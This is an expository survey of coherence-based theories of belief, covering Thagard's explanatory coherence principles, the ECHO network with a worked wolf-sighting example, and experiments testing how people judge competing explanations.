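# Coherence-based models of belief and credibility: Thagard's theory and the evidence on how people judge claims

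## Judging a claim by its fit with other beliefs

Coherence-based models of belief propose that people accept a claim when it fits well with their other beliefs and reject it when it fits badly. Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, published the best-known model of this kind in 1989, together with a computer program that implements it. The model draws on an old philosophical debate about what makes a belief reasonable and on a family of psychological theories from the 1940s and 1950s.

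Suppose Anna tells a friend that she saw a wolf in the city park this morning. The friend can consider only her support for this one claim: how far away the animal was, whether it was light yet, and how long she watched it. Or he can ask how well the claim fits with everything else he believes. He believes that no wolf has lived near the city for a century, that several people walk huskies in the park, and that Anna is careful and doesn't play pranks. Some of these beliefs support her report and others count against it, so he has to find the overall view that fits together best. His decision may also change his other beliefs, since he may have to revise what he thinks about the local wildlife if he accepts the report, or come to trust Anna's eyesight a little less if he rejects it.

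### Consistency and coherence

A proposition is what a statement asserts. It is either true or false, and a person can accept or reject it. A belief network is a set of beliefs and the relations of support and conflict between them. A set of propositions is logically consistent when all of them could be true at once.

Beliefs can be consistent without being coherent. Coherence is the degree to which they support or explain one another. The propositions "no wolf has lived within 300 kilometres of this city for a century" and "there was a wolf in the park this morning" are consistent, since a wolf could have walked a very long way. But they fit together badly, because the first is a reason to doubt the second and neither explains how the wolf got there. Suppose we also learn that a lorry carrying wolves to a zoo overturned on the ring road last night. This makes the set more coherent, though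 it was already consistent, because the accident explains why a wolf was in the park.

Philosophers have found it hard to define coherence exactly. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required every belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the others taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the problem with this requirement using three propositions about a robbery: John was at the crime scene at the time, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum of money the next day. These propositions clearly belong together, yet none follows logically from the other two. In 1946, C. I. Lewis proposed a weaker requirement, that the rest of the set raise the probability of each member, which the robbery set meets.

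Laurence BonJour's 1985 account treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for coherence. A system of beliefs becomes more coherent as the inferential connections between its beliefs grow in number and strength. It becomes less coherent when it divides into unconnected groups or contains unexplained anomalies, such as the wolf without the lorry. But BonJour said little about how to combine these criteria. If one system has more connections and its rival has fewer anomalies, his account does not settle which is more coherent. Using coherence to decide between claims requires a rule for adding up these gains and losses, and Thagard's principles supply one.

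### Foundationalism and coherentism

Philosophers' interest in coherence comes from a problem about reasons. If a belief needs a reason, and the reason is another belief, then that belief needs a reason too, and so on without end. Foundationalists hold that the chain stops at beliefs that do not get their support from other beliefs. Descartes required these to be self-evident truths, which leaves very little to build on; later foundationalists accepted starting points that further evidence can overturn. Coherentists deny that justification runs along a chain. On BonJour's version, a whole system of beliefs is justified by its coherence, and a single belief is justified only by belonging to such a system. Lewis compared the situation to a trial in which the agreement of several witnesses can be enough for a verdict, even though no single testimony would be.

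Coherentism is a view about what justifies beliefs. Some older philosophers also held that coherence makes a proposition true, but most modern coherentists do not. A novel can be perfectly coherent, so coherence alone seems to give beliefs no contact with the world. Most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. Critics then often classify them as weak foundationalists, so the line between coherentism and foundationalism is less sharp than their names suggest. Thagard's theory similarly gives a special role to reports of observation. A later section considers whether this is enough to make coherence a guide to truth.

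### Bayesian updating

The main rival to coherence as an account of good judgement is probability. In Bayesian updating, a person revises the probability of a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

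P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose the friend thinks there is a 1% chance that a wolf is in the park on a given morning. When there is a wolf, Anna reports it 90% of the time. When there isn't, she mistakes a dog for one 2% of the time. Over 1,000 mornings, a wolf would be there on 10, and Anna would report it on 9. She would also give about 20 false reports on the other 990 mornings. Only 9 of her roughly 29 reports would be right, so when she reports a wolf, the friend should raise his probability from 1% to about 31%. Although Anna is a good witness, she is still more likely to have seen a dog than a wolf.

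Suppose the park keeper then finds a dead deer, and that such a find is five times as likely with a wolf about as without one, whether or not Anna reported anything. The probability rises to about 69%. A Bayesian therefore also judges a claim in light of other beliefs. The friend's other beliefs affect the result through his starting probability and his estimates of how often Anna makes mistakes. Applying the rule requires a number for each of these, which a coherence judgement does not obviously require.

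Probabilists use the word "coherent" differently, for degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who is 31% sure that there was a wolf and 80% sure that there was not is incoherent in this sense. If he bets accordingly, he will pay 31 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the wolf was there and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it was not, spending $1.11 to win exactly $1. But a person can satisfy the axioms and still be 99% sure of the wolf for no reason, provided he is 1% sure of its absence. Here, "coherence" means fit between beliefs unless the context is explicitly probabilistic.

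### Balance and dissonance

Psychologists first approached coherence through the study of perception. The Gestalt psychologists, a school that began in Germany in the 1910s, argued that people perceive organised wholes and that the parts take their character from the whole. For example, people see three dots as a triangle. Vanman, Read and Miller (1995), in *Gestalt Principles and Parallel Constraint Satisfaction Processes*, trace to physics the school's view of the mind as a field of forces in which tension builds up and then drives the system towards equilibrium. Gestalt psychologists called the preferred end state *Prägnanz*, the clearest and simplest organisation that the conditions allow.

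Heider (1946), in *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, extended this idea from shapes to attitudes. His standard case has a person *p*, another person *o*, and a thing or event *x*. The relation between each pair is either positive or negative. It may be one of liking, or what Heider called a unit relation, such as owning or having made something. The triad is balanced if all three relations are positive, or if two are negative and one is positive. For example, it is balanced when a man likes what his friend likes, or when he likes a friend for getting rid of something he hated. Heider expected an unbalanced triad to produce forces towards balance, so that an attitude changes or the person sees the unit relation differently. If neither can change, tension remains.

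*Structural Balance* (Cartwright and Harary, 1956) expresses Heider's idea of balance as arithmetic. Each positive relation counts as +1 and each negative one as −1, and a triangle is balanced if the product of its three relations is +1. Heider had been unsure about triangles with three negative relations, but under this rule they are unbalanced.

An early study by Esch, which Heider described in 1958, illustrates the idea. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid and a bore. Bob likes some poems so much that he looks for the author to shake his hand, and discovers that Jim wrote them. Bob's relation to Jim is negative, but Bob and Jim each have a positive relation to the poems, so the product of the three signs is −1. *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) reports that 46% of participants expected Bob to think better of Jim, and 29% expected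 him to think worse of the poems. Most of the others resolved the conflict in another way, such as by having Bob doubt that Jim was really the author. These three answers each flip a different sign in the triangle, which restores balance.

The participants were predicting what a fictional character would do, so the study is direct evidence of how people expect minds to work, but only indirect evidence of how they do work. Other early tests put people closer to the situation, and their results were more mixed. In one described by Cartwright and Harary, a psychologist named Jordan asked participants to imagine themselves in 64 situations and rate how pleasant each would be. Participants rated unbalanced situations as less pleasant than balanced ones, as Heider's theory implied, but they also found negative relations unpleasant, even inside balanced triads.

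Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance became far more famous. In this theory, two pieces of knowledge are dissonant when one goes against what the other would lead a person to expect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Festinger, 1962) gives the example of a man standing unprotected in the rain who notices that he is not getting wet. Festinger held that dissonance is a motive, like hunger, and that people will change their opinions, their behaviour or even their perceptions to relieve it. In his best-known experiment, with James Carlsmith, students spent an hour on a boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. The students paid $1 had little excuse for the lie, and they afterwards rated the task appreciably more favourably than those paid $20 did.

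Later researchers mostly replaced the money with choice. They asked some students to write an essay against their own opinion and told others to do it, expecting opinions to change more among those who felt free to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, reported no significant difference between high and low choice. The 1983 study they built on had reported an enormous effect with ten people in each group. Students who wrote against their own opinion did end up closer to the essay's position than students who wrote a neutral essay. In the Association for Psychological Science's article *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers said this tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.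 The support is fairly weak, because thinking up arguments for a position can persuade a writer without any discomfort, and the choice condition was meant to distinguish this explanation from dissonance.

### Why the early theories stalled

By the 1980s some of the leading consistency theorists had become discouraged. Simon and Holyoak (2002) give several reasons in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition*. Festinger had defined dissonance for pairs of directly opposed elements, and balance research dealt mainly with triads, whereas a juror or a doctor has to reconcile dozens of beliefs. Dissonance research also shifted towards how people protect their self-image after doing something foolish or unkind. Robert Abelson, who had helped found the field, complained in 1983 that it now explained how people recover from "experimentally engineered major embarrassments".

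Balance theory can cover more than three elements. Cartwright and Harary extended the definition of balance to any finite number of elements in 1956, and Crandall, Silvia and colleagues (2007) point out in *Balance Theory, Unit Relations, and Attribution* that Heider never meant to stop at triads. But Cartwright and Harary's relations had no degrees of strength, and a definition of balance does not explain how people reach it. For example, balance theory implies that Bob will change something, but it does not explain why more people in Esch's study chose Jim than chose the poems.

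Another reason Festinger's account left out the process is that he placed dissonance after the decision. He cites an experiment by Jon Jecker in which high school girls rated 12 records, chose between two of them as a gift, and rated all the records again. Their ratings moved in favour of the chosen record only if they had received that record alone. Girls who had received both, or who did not yet know what they would get, showed no systematic change. Festinger concluded that people start to adjust once they have made a decision and its outcome is clear. If so, consistency can help people accept a conclusion they have already reached, but it has no part in reaching it. Simon and Holyoak took the opposite view and tested it with experiments on legal decisions.

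The field lacked a way to work out how a large set of beliefs would settle. In 1968 the psychologist Milton Rosenberg pictured the mind's attitudes as hundreds of metal disks tied together with red strings for opposition and green strings for support, and apologised for the "fanciful metaphor". Within twenty years, researchers were building networks much like the one he described, made of simple linked units that pass activation back and forth until the whole network settles. Thagard used one to compute which of several competing explanations the evidence best supports.

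### Describing judgement and recommending it

Experiments can support or undermine the descriptive thesis that people judge claims by coherence. The normative thesis that they should do so needs an argument that coherent beliefs tend to be true, or at least that people who seek coherence do better than people who don't. Data on how participants judge claims cannot supply that argument.

Simon and Read treat coherence as "value-neutral". They argue that people move towards whatever conclusion best fits the beliefs they already hold. The conclusion will usually be sound if those beliefs and the connections between them are sound, but the same process will just as easily produce a biased conclusion if a prejudice carries too much weight. They also hold that reasoning should run from evidence to conclusion, so a conclusion someone already holds should not change how good the evidence looks. Coherence-based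 reasoning can easily violate this norm.

Bob's two main options are to think better of Jim or to think worse of the poems. Either change would restore balance, but this norm favors the first. Good poems are some evidence of an interesting mind, so Bob has a reason to think better of Jim. He has hardly any reason to think worse of the poems because Jim wrote them, since the words are the same ones he admired an hour earlier.

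## Explanatory coherence: the seven principles and the ECHO program

BonJour's account had no rule for adding up gains and losses in coherence. Thagard (1989) supplied one in *Explanatory coherence*. Seven principles state when two propositions support or oppose each other, and a computer program, ECHO, combines these pairwise relations to determine which propositions to accept or reject.

Most of the support in the theory comes from explanation. Anna's report supports the hypothesis that a wolf was in the park because a wolf would explain the report. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, traces it at least to Aristotle, who thought the planets must be near because that would explain why they do not twinkle.

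### The seven principles

In Thagard's terms, two propositions cohere if they hold together and incohere if they resist holding together. Under the principle of symmetry, both relations are mutual, so if P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. The wolf hypothesis therefore supports Anna's report just as the report supports the hypothesis. Conditional probability is not symmetric. In the earlier example, Anna had a 90% chance of reporting a wolf if there was one, but the chance of a wolf given her report was only 31%.

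The principle of explanation has three parts:

- A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains. The wolf hypothesis coheres with Anna's report and with the dead deer. The thing explained can also be another hypothesis, as when the lorry accident explains how a wolf reached the park.
- Propositions that explain something together cohere with each other. "A lorry carrying wolves overturned" and "a cage broke open in the crash" jointly explain the escape, so each supports the other.
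- The more propositions an explanation needs, the weaker all of these relations become.

Explanation has to mean more than logical implication here, because premises that imply something still imply it after someone adds an irrelevant premise. Thagard's example is a scientist who tells a conference that general relativity and today's baseball scores explain the motion of the planets. If that counted as an explanation, the baseball scores would cohere with the motion of the planets.

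Analogy can also make propositions cohere, but only when they are part of analogous explanations; resemblance alone is not enough. If P1 explains Q1, P2 explains Q2, P1 resembles P2 and Q1 resembles Q2, then P1 coheres with P2 and Q1 with Q2. Darwin drew this kind of analogy between selective breeding and natural selection. Selective breeding explains how domestic animals came to differ from their ancestors, and natural selection explains a similar divergence among wild species.

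The principle of data priority gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own. Thagard argues that we have learned from experience that our observations are usually true, so we should believe them unless we have a substantial reason not to. He counts generalisations from observations as data too. We can still reject an observation. If a laboratory assistant records a temperature of −20°C for a beaker of water that she is stirring, the best explanation is that she misread the thermometer.

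Contradictory propositions incohere. This principle covers contradictions in meaning as well as in logical form, so "this ball is black all over" incoheres with "this ball is white all over".

According to the principle of acceptability, how acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others in the system. A hypothesis is less acceptable if it explains only a few of the relevant observations and many remain unexplained. Thagard imagines an economic theory that explains the stock market crashes of 1929 and 1987 but not the many similar events. Even if it were the best available explanation of those two crashes, economists would not accept it as part of their general theory.

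The seventh principle, system coherence, is that the coherence of the whole set depends on the pairwise relations among its members. The news of the lorry accident, for example, raised the coherence of the friend's beliefs as a whole.

### Simplicity and competition between hypotheses

Scientists usually prefer simple theories. In Thagard's theory, this preference needs no separate principle because it follows from the principle of explanation, under which hypotheses get less support when they are needed together to explain something. For example, the hypothesis that Anna mistook a husky for a wolf may explain her report by itself, while the hypothesis that she was lying needs a second assumption, such as that she has lately taken up practical jokes. In ECHO, a hypothesis that explains a piece of evidence alone is linked to it with a weight of .04. If the explanation needs two hypotheses,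 each link has a weight of .02, so each hypothesis gets half as much support from the evidence.

The theory lets a core hypothesis that appears in twenty explanations gain support from all twenty, and does not penalise it for explaining so much. It mainly penalises extra assumptions brought in to deal with one awkward fact, because such an assumption has only a single weakened link to the evidence.

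In Thagard's 1989 version of the theory, contradiction was the only general source of conflict between rival hypotheses, and he stretched the word to cover rivals that could both be true. For example, scientists generally treat a meteorite impact and a fall in sea level as alternative explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, even though both could have happened. Later versions reserve "contradiction" for real contradictions and add a principle of competition. Under this principle, two hypotheses that explain the same proposition incohere unless they are explanatorily connected, meaning that one helps to explain the other or that they jointly help to explain something. The revised list drops system coherence as a separate principle, so it still has seven.

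The competition principle is a sensible default, but it can treat compatible hypotheses as rivals. A patient's cough may come from both asthma and an infection. Thagard acknowledges that a patient can have more than one disease, but the principle makes an exception only for hypotheses with an explanatory connection. If the asthma did not cause the infection and no symptom requires both, the diagnoses still compete, and support for one counts against the other.

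### How ECHO works

ECHO takes as input a list of propositions, a list of which ones are data, and statements about what explains, contradicts or is analogous to what. It does not read texts or discover explanations. From this input it builds a network of simple units, much like Rosenberg's disks and strings, and lets the network settle. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, describe a general version of the procedure. Applied to explanations, it runs as follows:

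1. Create one unit for each proposition.
2. Join two units by an excitatory link, which has a positive weight, if their propositions cohere.
3. Join two units by an inhibitory link, which has a negative weight, if their propositions incohere.
4. Join the unit for each observation to a special evidence unit, whose activation always stays at 1.
5. Give all the other units a small starting activation, such as .01, and update them all at the same time, again and again.
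6. Stop when the activations no longer change. Accept the propositions whose units finish above 0 and reject the others.

An activation is a number between −1 and 1. To update unit j, ECHO first adds up its net input, which is the activation of each neighbour multiplied by the weight of the link to it:

net_j = Σ_i w_ij × a_i(t)

It then calculates the new activation, where d is the decay rate:

If net_j > 0: a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − d) + net_j × (1 − a_j(t))

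Otherwise: a_j(t+1) = a_j(t) × (1 − d) + net_j × (a_j(t) + 1)

The first term moves the unit's activation slightly towards 0 on each cycle, so it fades without support. The second term raises or lowers the activation according to the net input. This effect weakens as the activation approaches the limit in that direction, which keeps activations between −1 and 1. Thagard's standard settings are .04 for excitation, −.06 for inhibition and .05 for decay.

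ECHO implements data priority through the evidence unit. Activation spreads from this unit to the observations, then to the hypotheses that explain them, and then to any deeper hypotheses that explain those. Observations can still be rejected, because other links can lower their activation.

### A small network worked by hand

Suppose H1 is the hypothesis that a wolf was in the park, and H2 is the hypothesis that there are no wolves in the area and Anna mistook a husky for one. The evidence is Anna's report (E1) and the keeper's discovery of a dead deer (E2). H1 explains both observations, H2 explains only Anna's report, and the two hypotheses contradict each other.

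This gives three excitatory links between hypotheses and evidence (H1–E1, H1–E2 and H2–E1), one inhibitory link between H1 and H2, and a link of weight .04 from the evidence unit to each observation. Every unit except the evidence unit starts with an activation of .01.

In the first cycle, H1 receives .04 × .01 from each of the two observations and −.06 × .01 from H2, for a net input of .0002. Its new activation is .01 × .95 + .0002 × .99, or about .0097. Only one observation supports H2, so its net input is −.0002 and its new activation is .01 × .95 − .0002 × 1.01, or about .0093. Decay has slightly lowered the activation of both hypotheses. The evidence unit has also raised both observations to about .05, which increases their support for the hypotheses in the second cycle. H1 rises to .0126 and H2 to .0102.

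| Cycle | H1 (wolf) | H2 (husky) | E1 (report) | E2 (deer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .010 | .010 | .010 | .010 |
| 1 | .0097 | .0093 | .050 | .049 |
| 10 | .097 | .039 | .289 | .285 |
| 20 | .229 | .059 | .421 | .411 |
| 40 | .389 | .015 | .513 | .506 |
| Settled | .51 | −.17 | .52 | .55 |

H2's activation rises for about twenty cycles because it gains more from Anna's report than it loses to H1 and to decay. But H1 has two sources of support, so its activation grows faster, and it inhibits H2 more strongly as it grows. Once H1's activation is more than two-thirds of E1's, at around the 30th cycle, H2 receives more inhibition than excitation. H2's activation falls below 0 at around the 45th cycle. ECHO therefore accepts the wolf hypothesis and rejects the husky hypothesis.

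The activations of the observations have also changed. Two hypotheses explain Anna's report and only one explains the deer, yet the report ends with a slightly lower activation than the deer observation. The rejected husky hypothesis has a negative activation and a positive link to the report, so it lowers the report's activation. Because links are symmetric, a conclusion can change the activation of the evidence for it.

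### Scientific revolutions and murder trials

Thagard first tested ECHO on famous scientific arguments. According to the phlogiston theory, burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier argued that they combine with oxygen from the air, which explains why metals gain weight when they burn or turn to powder in a furnace. When Thagard gave it Lavoisier's argument, ECHO accepted the oxygen hypotheses and rejected the phlogiston ones.

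ECHO also favoured evolution over creationism when Thagard gave it Darwin's argument. This case makes more use of the theory's principles, because the analogy with animal breeding adds support and some hypotheses explain others. Natural selection helps explain how species evolved, and their evolution explains observations such as the distribution of species between continents.

Both simulations took their inputs from the winning side's own arguments. They show that the principles can account for why Lavoisier and Darwin thought their theories were better. They are weaker evidence that a neutral scientist of the time would have agreed, because a phlogiston theorist might have listed different facts.

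*Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence* (Eliasmith and Thagard, 1997) reports a later simulation, of the early nineteenth-century dispute over whether light consists of waves or particles, and includes the complete input so that readers can check it. The input contains 31 propositions, 23 of them observations. The wave theory explains 21 of the observations and needs an auxiliary hypothesis for only one of those. The particle theory explains 11 and needs auxiliary hypotheses for four. The hypothesis that light is a wave finished with an activation of .94, and the hypothesis that it is a stream of particles with −.85.

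In his 1989 article, Thagard also applied ECHO to two murder trials. Robert Chambers killed Jennifer Levin in New York's Central Park in 1986 and said it was an accident. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter while the jury was still deliberating, so there is no verdict to compare with a simulation. Craig Peyer, a California highway patrolman, stood trial in 1988 for murdering Cara Knott, a student. ECHO rejected the hypothesis that Peyer was innocent, but the jury could not agree. A second jury convicted him later that year.

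The first jury's disagreement remains a problem for the simulation despite the later conviction. A single network represents one set of beliefs, but jurors may disagree about which facts matter or what explains them, so modelling a hung jury would require several networks. The threshold for acceptance is also much lower than the legal standard. A hypothesis of guilt that finishes with an activation just above 0 has done better than its rival, but it could be far from proved beyond reasonable doubt.

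### Could a few equations replace the network?

The philosopher Clark Glymour suggested in 1992 that a few simple equations could replace ECHO's calculations. In many of the examples, just counting explanations would favor the same hypothesis. The wolf hypothesis leads the husky hypothesis by two observations to one, and the wave hypothesis leads the particle hypothesis by 21 to 11.

Thagard replied that Glymour's equations gave unacceptable results in at least one historical case, where they favoured some propositions of Ptolemy's astronomy over those of Copernicus. More generally, he rejected simple counts because the support a proposition gives depends on how acceptable that proposition is. A hypothesis should gain little from explaining three observations if all three are probably mistakes. The acceptability of those observations depends in turn on other propositions, so ECHO adjusts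 the acceptability of all the propositions together.

Thagard and Verbeurgt later argued on mathematical grounds that a simple solution is unlikely. Finding the most coherent way to accept and reject propositions belongs to a class of problems for which computer scientists know no efficient exact method. This is a good reason to doubt that a few equations could solve every possible case, but a simpler method might still work well on the cases that scientists and jurors actually face. Thagard and Verbeurgt found that a method without a neural network largely matched ECHO on the examples they tried. This method repeatedly switches one proposition between accepted and rejected, choosing the switch that most improves the fit.

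### What the network leaves out

ECHO breaks joint explanations into pairs, and Schoch (2000), in *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence*, argues that this misrepresents them. Suppose the overturned lorry and the broken cage together explain the wolf's escape. ECHO links the lorry to the escape, the cage to the escape, and the lorry to the cage. If inspectors then find the cage intact, the lorry accident no longer explains the escape, but its link to the escape remains. Rejecting the cage hypothesis does weaken the lorry hypothesis through the link between them, but this wrongly casts doubt on whether the accident happened. Schoch's alternative measures coherence from the truth of the whole explanation together with the truth of what it explains.

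Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, object that ECHO's principles are outside the network, so nothing that happens inside it can change them. In a scientific revolution, they argue, scientists may also change their minds about what counts as an explanation. Aristotle's followers could explain a falling stone by saying it was moving to its natural place. By Galileo's time, this kind of explanation was losing its appeal, and mathematical prediction was becoming more important. ECHO can compare two theories once someone has decided what each one explains, but it cannot model that change in standards. Mangan and Palmer sketch a network that would represent the principles as units and learn which ones to rely on, though they had not worked out the details.

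Mangan and Palmer also point out that ECHO lets the network settle once and compares the activations of individual hypotheses, rather than choosing the hypothesis that makes the whole system most coherent. They would instead switch on one hypothesis at a time, let the network settle around it, and choose the hypothesis that produces the most coherent network. Thagard and Verbeurgt's later definition of coherence scores whole sets of accepted and rejected propositions, but ECHO only approximates the set with the best score.

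### Who decides what goes in?

The most serious worry about the simulations is that the programmer may be deciding the result. The programmer chooses the weights, lists the propositions and specifies which propositions explain which. With enough freedom over these choices, a programmer could make ECHO accept almost any theory over its rivals.

On the weights, Thagard answers that he uses the same settings for every example. For most of the major cases, he also ran the program 1,000 times with excitation, inhibition and decay each varying between .01 and .1. ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. Eliasmith and Thagard go further, writing that the exact weights are unimportant if inhibition is stronger than excitation, because this ensures that ECHO will not accept two contradictory propositions.

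The wolf network is a counterexample to that stronger claim. If the inhibitory weight is −.045 instead of −.06, inhibition is still stronger than excitation, but H1 settles at about .46 and H2 at about .02. ECHO then accepts both the hypothesis that there was a wolf and the hypothesis that there was no wolf. H1's activation is still much higher than H2's, so the ranking is more robust than the division into accepted and rejected propositions.

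The choice of propositions can matter more. The friend knows very well that nobody has recorded a wolf near the city for a century, but the wolf network omits this. Suppose we add it as a third observation, E3, and say that H2 explains it, since H2 includes the claim that there are no wolves in the area. Each hypothesis now explains Anna's report and one other observation. With the standard settings, both settle at about .32. The wolf hypothesis won clearly without E3, but now the two hypotheses tie, and ECHO accepts both even though they contradict each other.

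Thagard answers this part of the objection by saying that the theory applies to explanations scientists have actually proposed, so the programmer should take the input from the historical record. Eliasmith and Thagard did this unusually carefully. Their main source was a table that Baden Powell published in 1833, comparing how well the two theories explained each phenomenon. Powell supported the wave theory, though he said he had given the particle theory every advantage.

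Powell graded each explanation as perfect or imperfect, but the input to ECHO does not distinguish between them. This helps the particle theory, since Powell graded six of its 11 explanations imperfect, compared with three of the wave theory's 21. However, Eliasmith and Thagard added an observation, not in the table, that counts against the particle theory. Particle theorists had supposed that forces at the edges of a slit bend the light, which implied that the slit's mass and shape should matter, but they do not. The addition probably did not decide the result, because the wave theory explained almost twice as many observations.

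A historical record therefore limits the programmer's freedom, although someone still has to turn it into a list of explanations. Researchers who study living people can instead ask participants what explains what, use the answers to build each person's network, and check whether ECHO predicts what that person believes.

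## Do people's judgements of explanations follow the principles?

Thagard's principles predict which explanations people will prefer. The psychologists Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested four of these predictions in three studies, published in 1993 as *Explanatory Coherence in Social Explanations*. In one task, participants read about Cheryl, who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Participants could explain all three symptoms by supposing that she was pregnant, or explain each one separately by supposing that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a virus. They preferred the pregnancy explanation, as Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) recount in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*.

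That preference fits the theory, since the pregnancy hypothesis explains more of the evidence than any of its rivals and needs no other hypothesis to do so. It also fits probability theory. If each of the four conditions had a 5% chance of being present, independently of the others, the chance of the other three all being present would be 1 in 8,000. So the Cheryl task supports the principles but doesn't show that people use coherence instead of probability.

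*Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction* (Van Overwalle, 1997) summarises the results of the whole series. People preferred explanations that covered more of the evidence and needed fewer assumptions. They rated an explanation more highly when something else explained it, and their ratings depended on which alternatives were available. ECHO's activations closely matched the participants' ratings.

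Van Overwalle accepts these findings but thinks ECHO is the wrong model of them. ECHO ignores how often a cause and its effect occur together. Suppose 90% of patients recover after taking a pill, and 90% recover without it. If the programmer enters "the pill explains the recovery", ECHO gives the pill just as much support as if nobody recovered without it. ECHO also cannot learn such links from experience. Van Overwalle simulated Read and Marcus-Newhall's data with a network that does learn, in which activation passes only from causes to effects. The network reproduced all four effects, though not perfectly, and often fitted the ratings better than ECHO.

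Read and Montoya (1999), in *A Feedback Neural Network Model of Causal Learning and Causal Reasoning*, replied with a network that learns but still passes activation in both directions, with a separate link for each. They trained it on examples in which lightning was more likely than a campfire to start a forest fire, but most forest fires had followed a campfire. When they switched on each cause in turn, lightning activated "forest fire" more strongly than a campfire did (.35 against .16). When they switched on "forest fire", it activated the campfire more strongly than the lightning (.37 against .27). ECHO cannot represent this difference because its links have the same weight in both directions. Read and Montoya report that their kind of network also handles the coherence principles. The 1993 ratings are therefore evidence for the principles, but they do not show that people apply them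 the way ECHO does.

### Ziptons and blinkons

Schank and Ranney (1991), in *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence*, compared ECHO with people's beliefs about whole sets of propositions. They wrote four short texts about invented disputes, so that participants would have little prior knowledge of them. In the physics text, Sue and Amy are trying to identify a particle. Sue thinks it is a "zipton", which would explain its charge and high energy. Amy thinks it is a "blinkon", which would explain its high energy and baryon number. Sue adds that physicists think ziptons are rather common, which explains why she believes the particle is one.

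Forty-eight people aged 18 to 60 read versions of all four texts and rated how believable each statement was, from 1 to 7. In one version they gave ratings at three points. The first text was like the one above. The second added a fact that only Amy's hypothesis explains, the particle's positive spin. The third added a background claim for Amy's side as well, that physicists think blinkons are easy to detect. The average ratings across the four subjects were:

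| Statement | First text | New fact added | Background claim added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue's hypothesis | 3.58 | 3.27 | 3.35 |
| Amy's hypothesis | 3.48 | 4.12 | 4.29 |
| Background claim for Sue's | 4.81 | 4.73 | 4.69 |
| Background claim for Amy's | – | – | 4.73 |

ECHO predicts that the new fact will reverse the order of the two hypotheses, and ratings of Amy's hypothesis did rise significantly and overtake Sue's. This is good evidence for breadth, because the experimenters changed only one thing and the ratings moved as the theory implies.

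The results supported the other principles less well. In the first text, each hypothesis explains two facts, but only Sue's has a background claim to explain it, so ECHO prefers Sue's. Participants also preferred it, but not significantly. Adding a background claim to explain Amy's hypothesis raised its rating slightly, but not significantly. These participants therefore gave little or no credit to a hypothesis for being explained, although Read and Marcus-Newhall had found that people do. In ECHO, Sue's hypothesis loses activation as Amy's gains it, but participants' ratings of Sue's did not fall significantly. They tended to treat the two hypotheses as compatible even though the texts said that they conflicted.

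The biggest mismatch concerned the background claims. People found them more believable than the hypotheses they explain, while ECHO gave them lower activations under a wide range of settings. Interviews suggested that this was because some participants took "physicists think" as a polite way of saying that physicists know, while others drew on what they already believed. One man, for example, relied on his belief that there are few types of wine. Schank and Ranney called such support "presumed backing" and modelled it by giving the background claims half the data priority of an observation.

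With the original settings, the rank correlation between individual participants' ratings and ECHO's activations was .67, where 1 would mean that both put the statements in the same order. It rose to .77 with presumed backing, and to .78 after some adjustment of the settings. The .67 figure is a fairer measure of how well ECHO predicts people's ratings, because Schank and Ranney made the changes after seeing how people had answered.

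They also varied the order in which people read the two sides of a dispute and found no significant effect. This is consistent with ECHO, which processes all the propositions at once.

### Limiting attention

ECHO updates every unit on every cycle, however large the network, which people cannot do. Hoadley, Ranney and Schank (1994), in *WanderECHO*, imagine that you tell a visitor your mother's maiden name, Smith, and he replies that he must move his car. The reply makes sense if the visitor remembers that your uncle dumps rubbish on cars outside his house, that your family is very small, and that the visitor has just parked by a sign reading "The Smiths". Each step is easy, but hardly anyone would connect these facts.

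Their program, WanderECHO, updates one unit at a time. It picks the first unit at random, then moves to a linked unit with a probability proportional to the strength of the link. In the wolf network, the program would move from the wolf hypothesis to the husky hypothesis (link strength .06) 43% of the time and to each of the two observations (link strength .04) 29% of the time. The program stops when recent updates have changed little, even if other parts of the network have not settled.

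Hoadley and colleagues ran it 200 times on each of the zipton experiment's networks and compared the average activations with the 21 average ratings. Standard ECHO's correlation with the ratings was .72, and ECHO with settings chosen afterwards to fit the data reached about .94. The eight versions of WanderECHO had correlations between .91 and .97.

These correlations mostly reflect the gap between the reported facts, which participants rated about 6.5 out of 7, and the hypotheses and background claims, which they rated between 3.3 and 4.8. Scoring every fact as 1 and everything else as 0, with no network, gives a correlation of about .95 with the same 21 averages, although these scores contain no information about what explains what. The tuned version of ECHO did almost the same thing. In one of the three networks, it gave every fact an activation of .396 and the other propositions activations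 between .001 and .032. A high correlation here shows that people believe reported observations more than conjectures, as data priority implies, but it provides little evidence about whether they weigh explanations as ECHO does.

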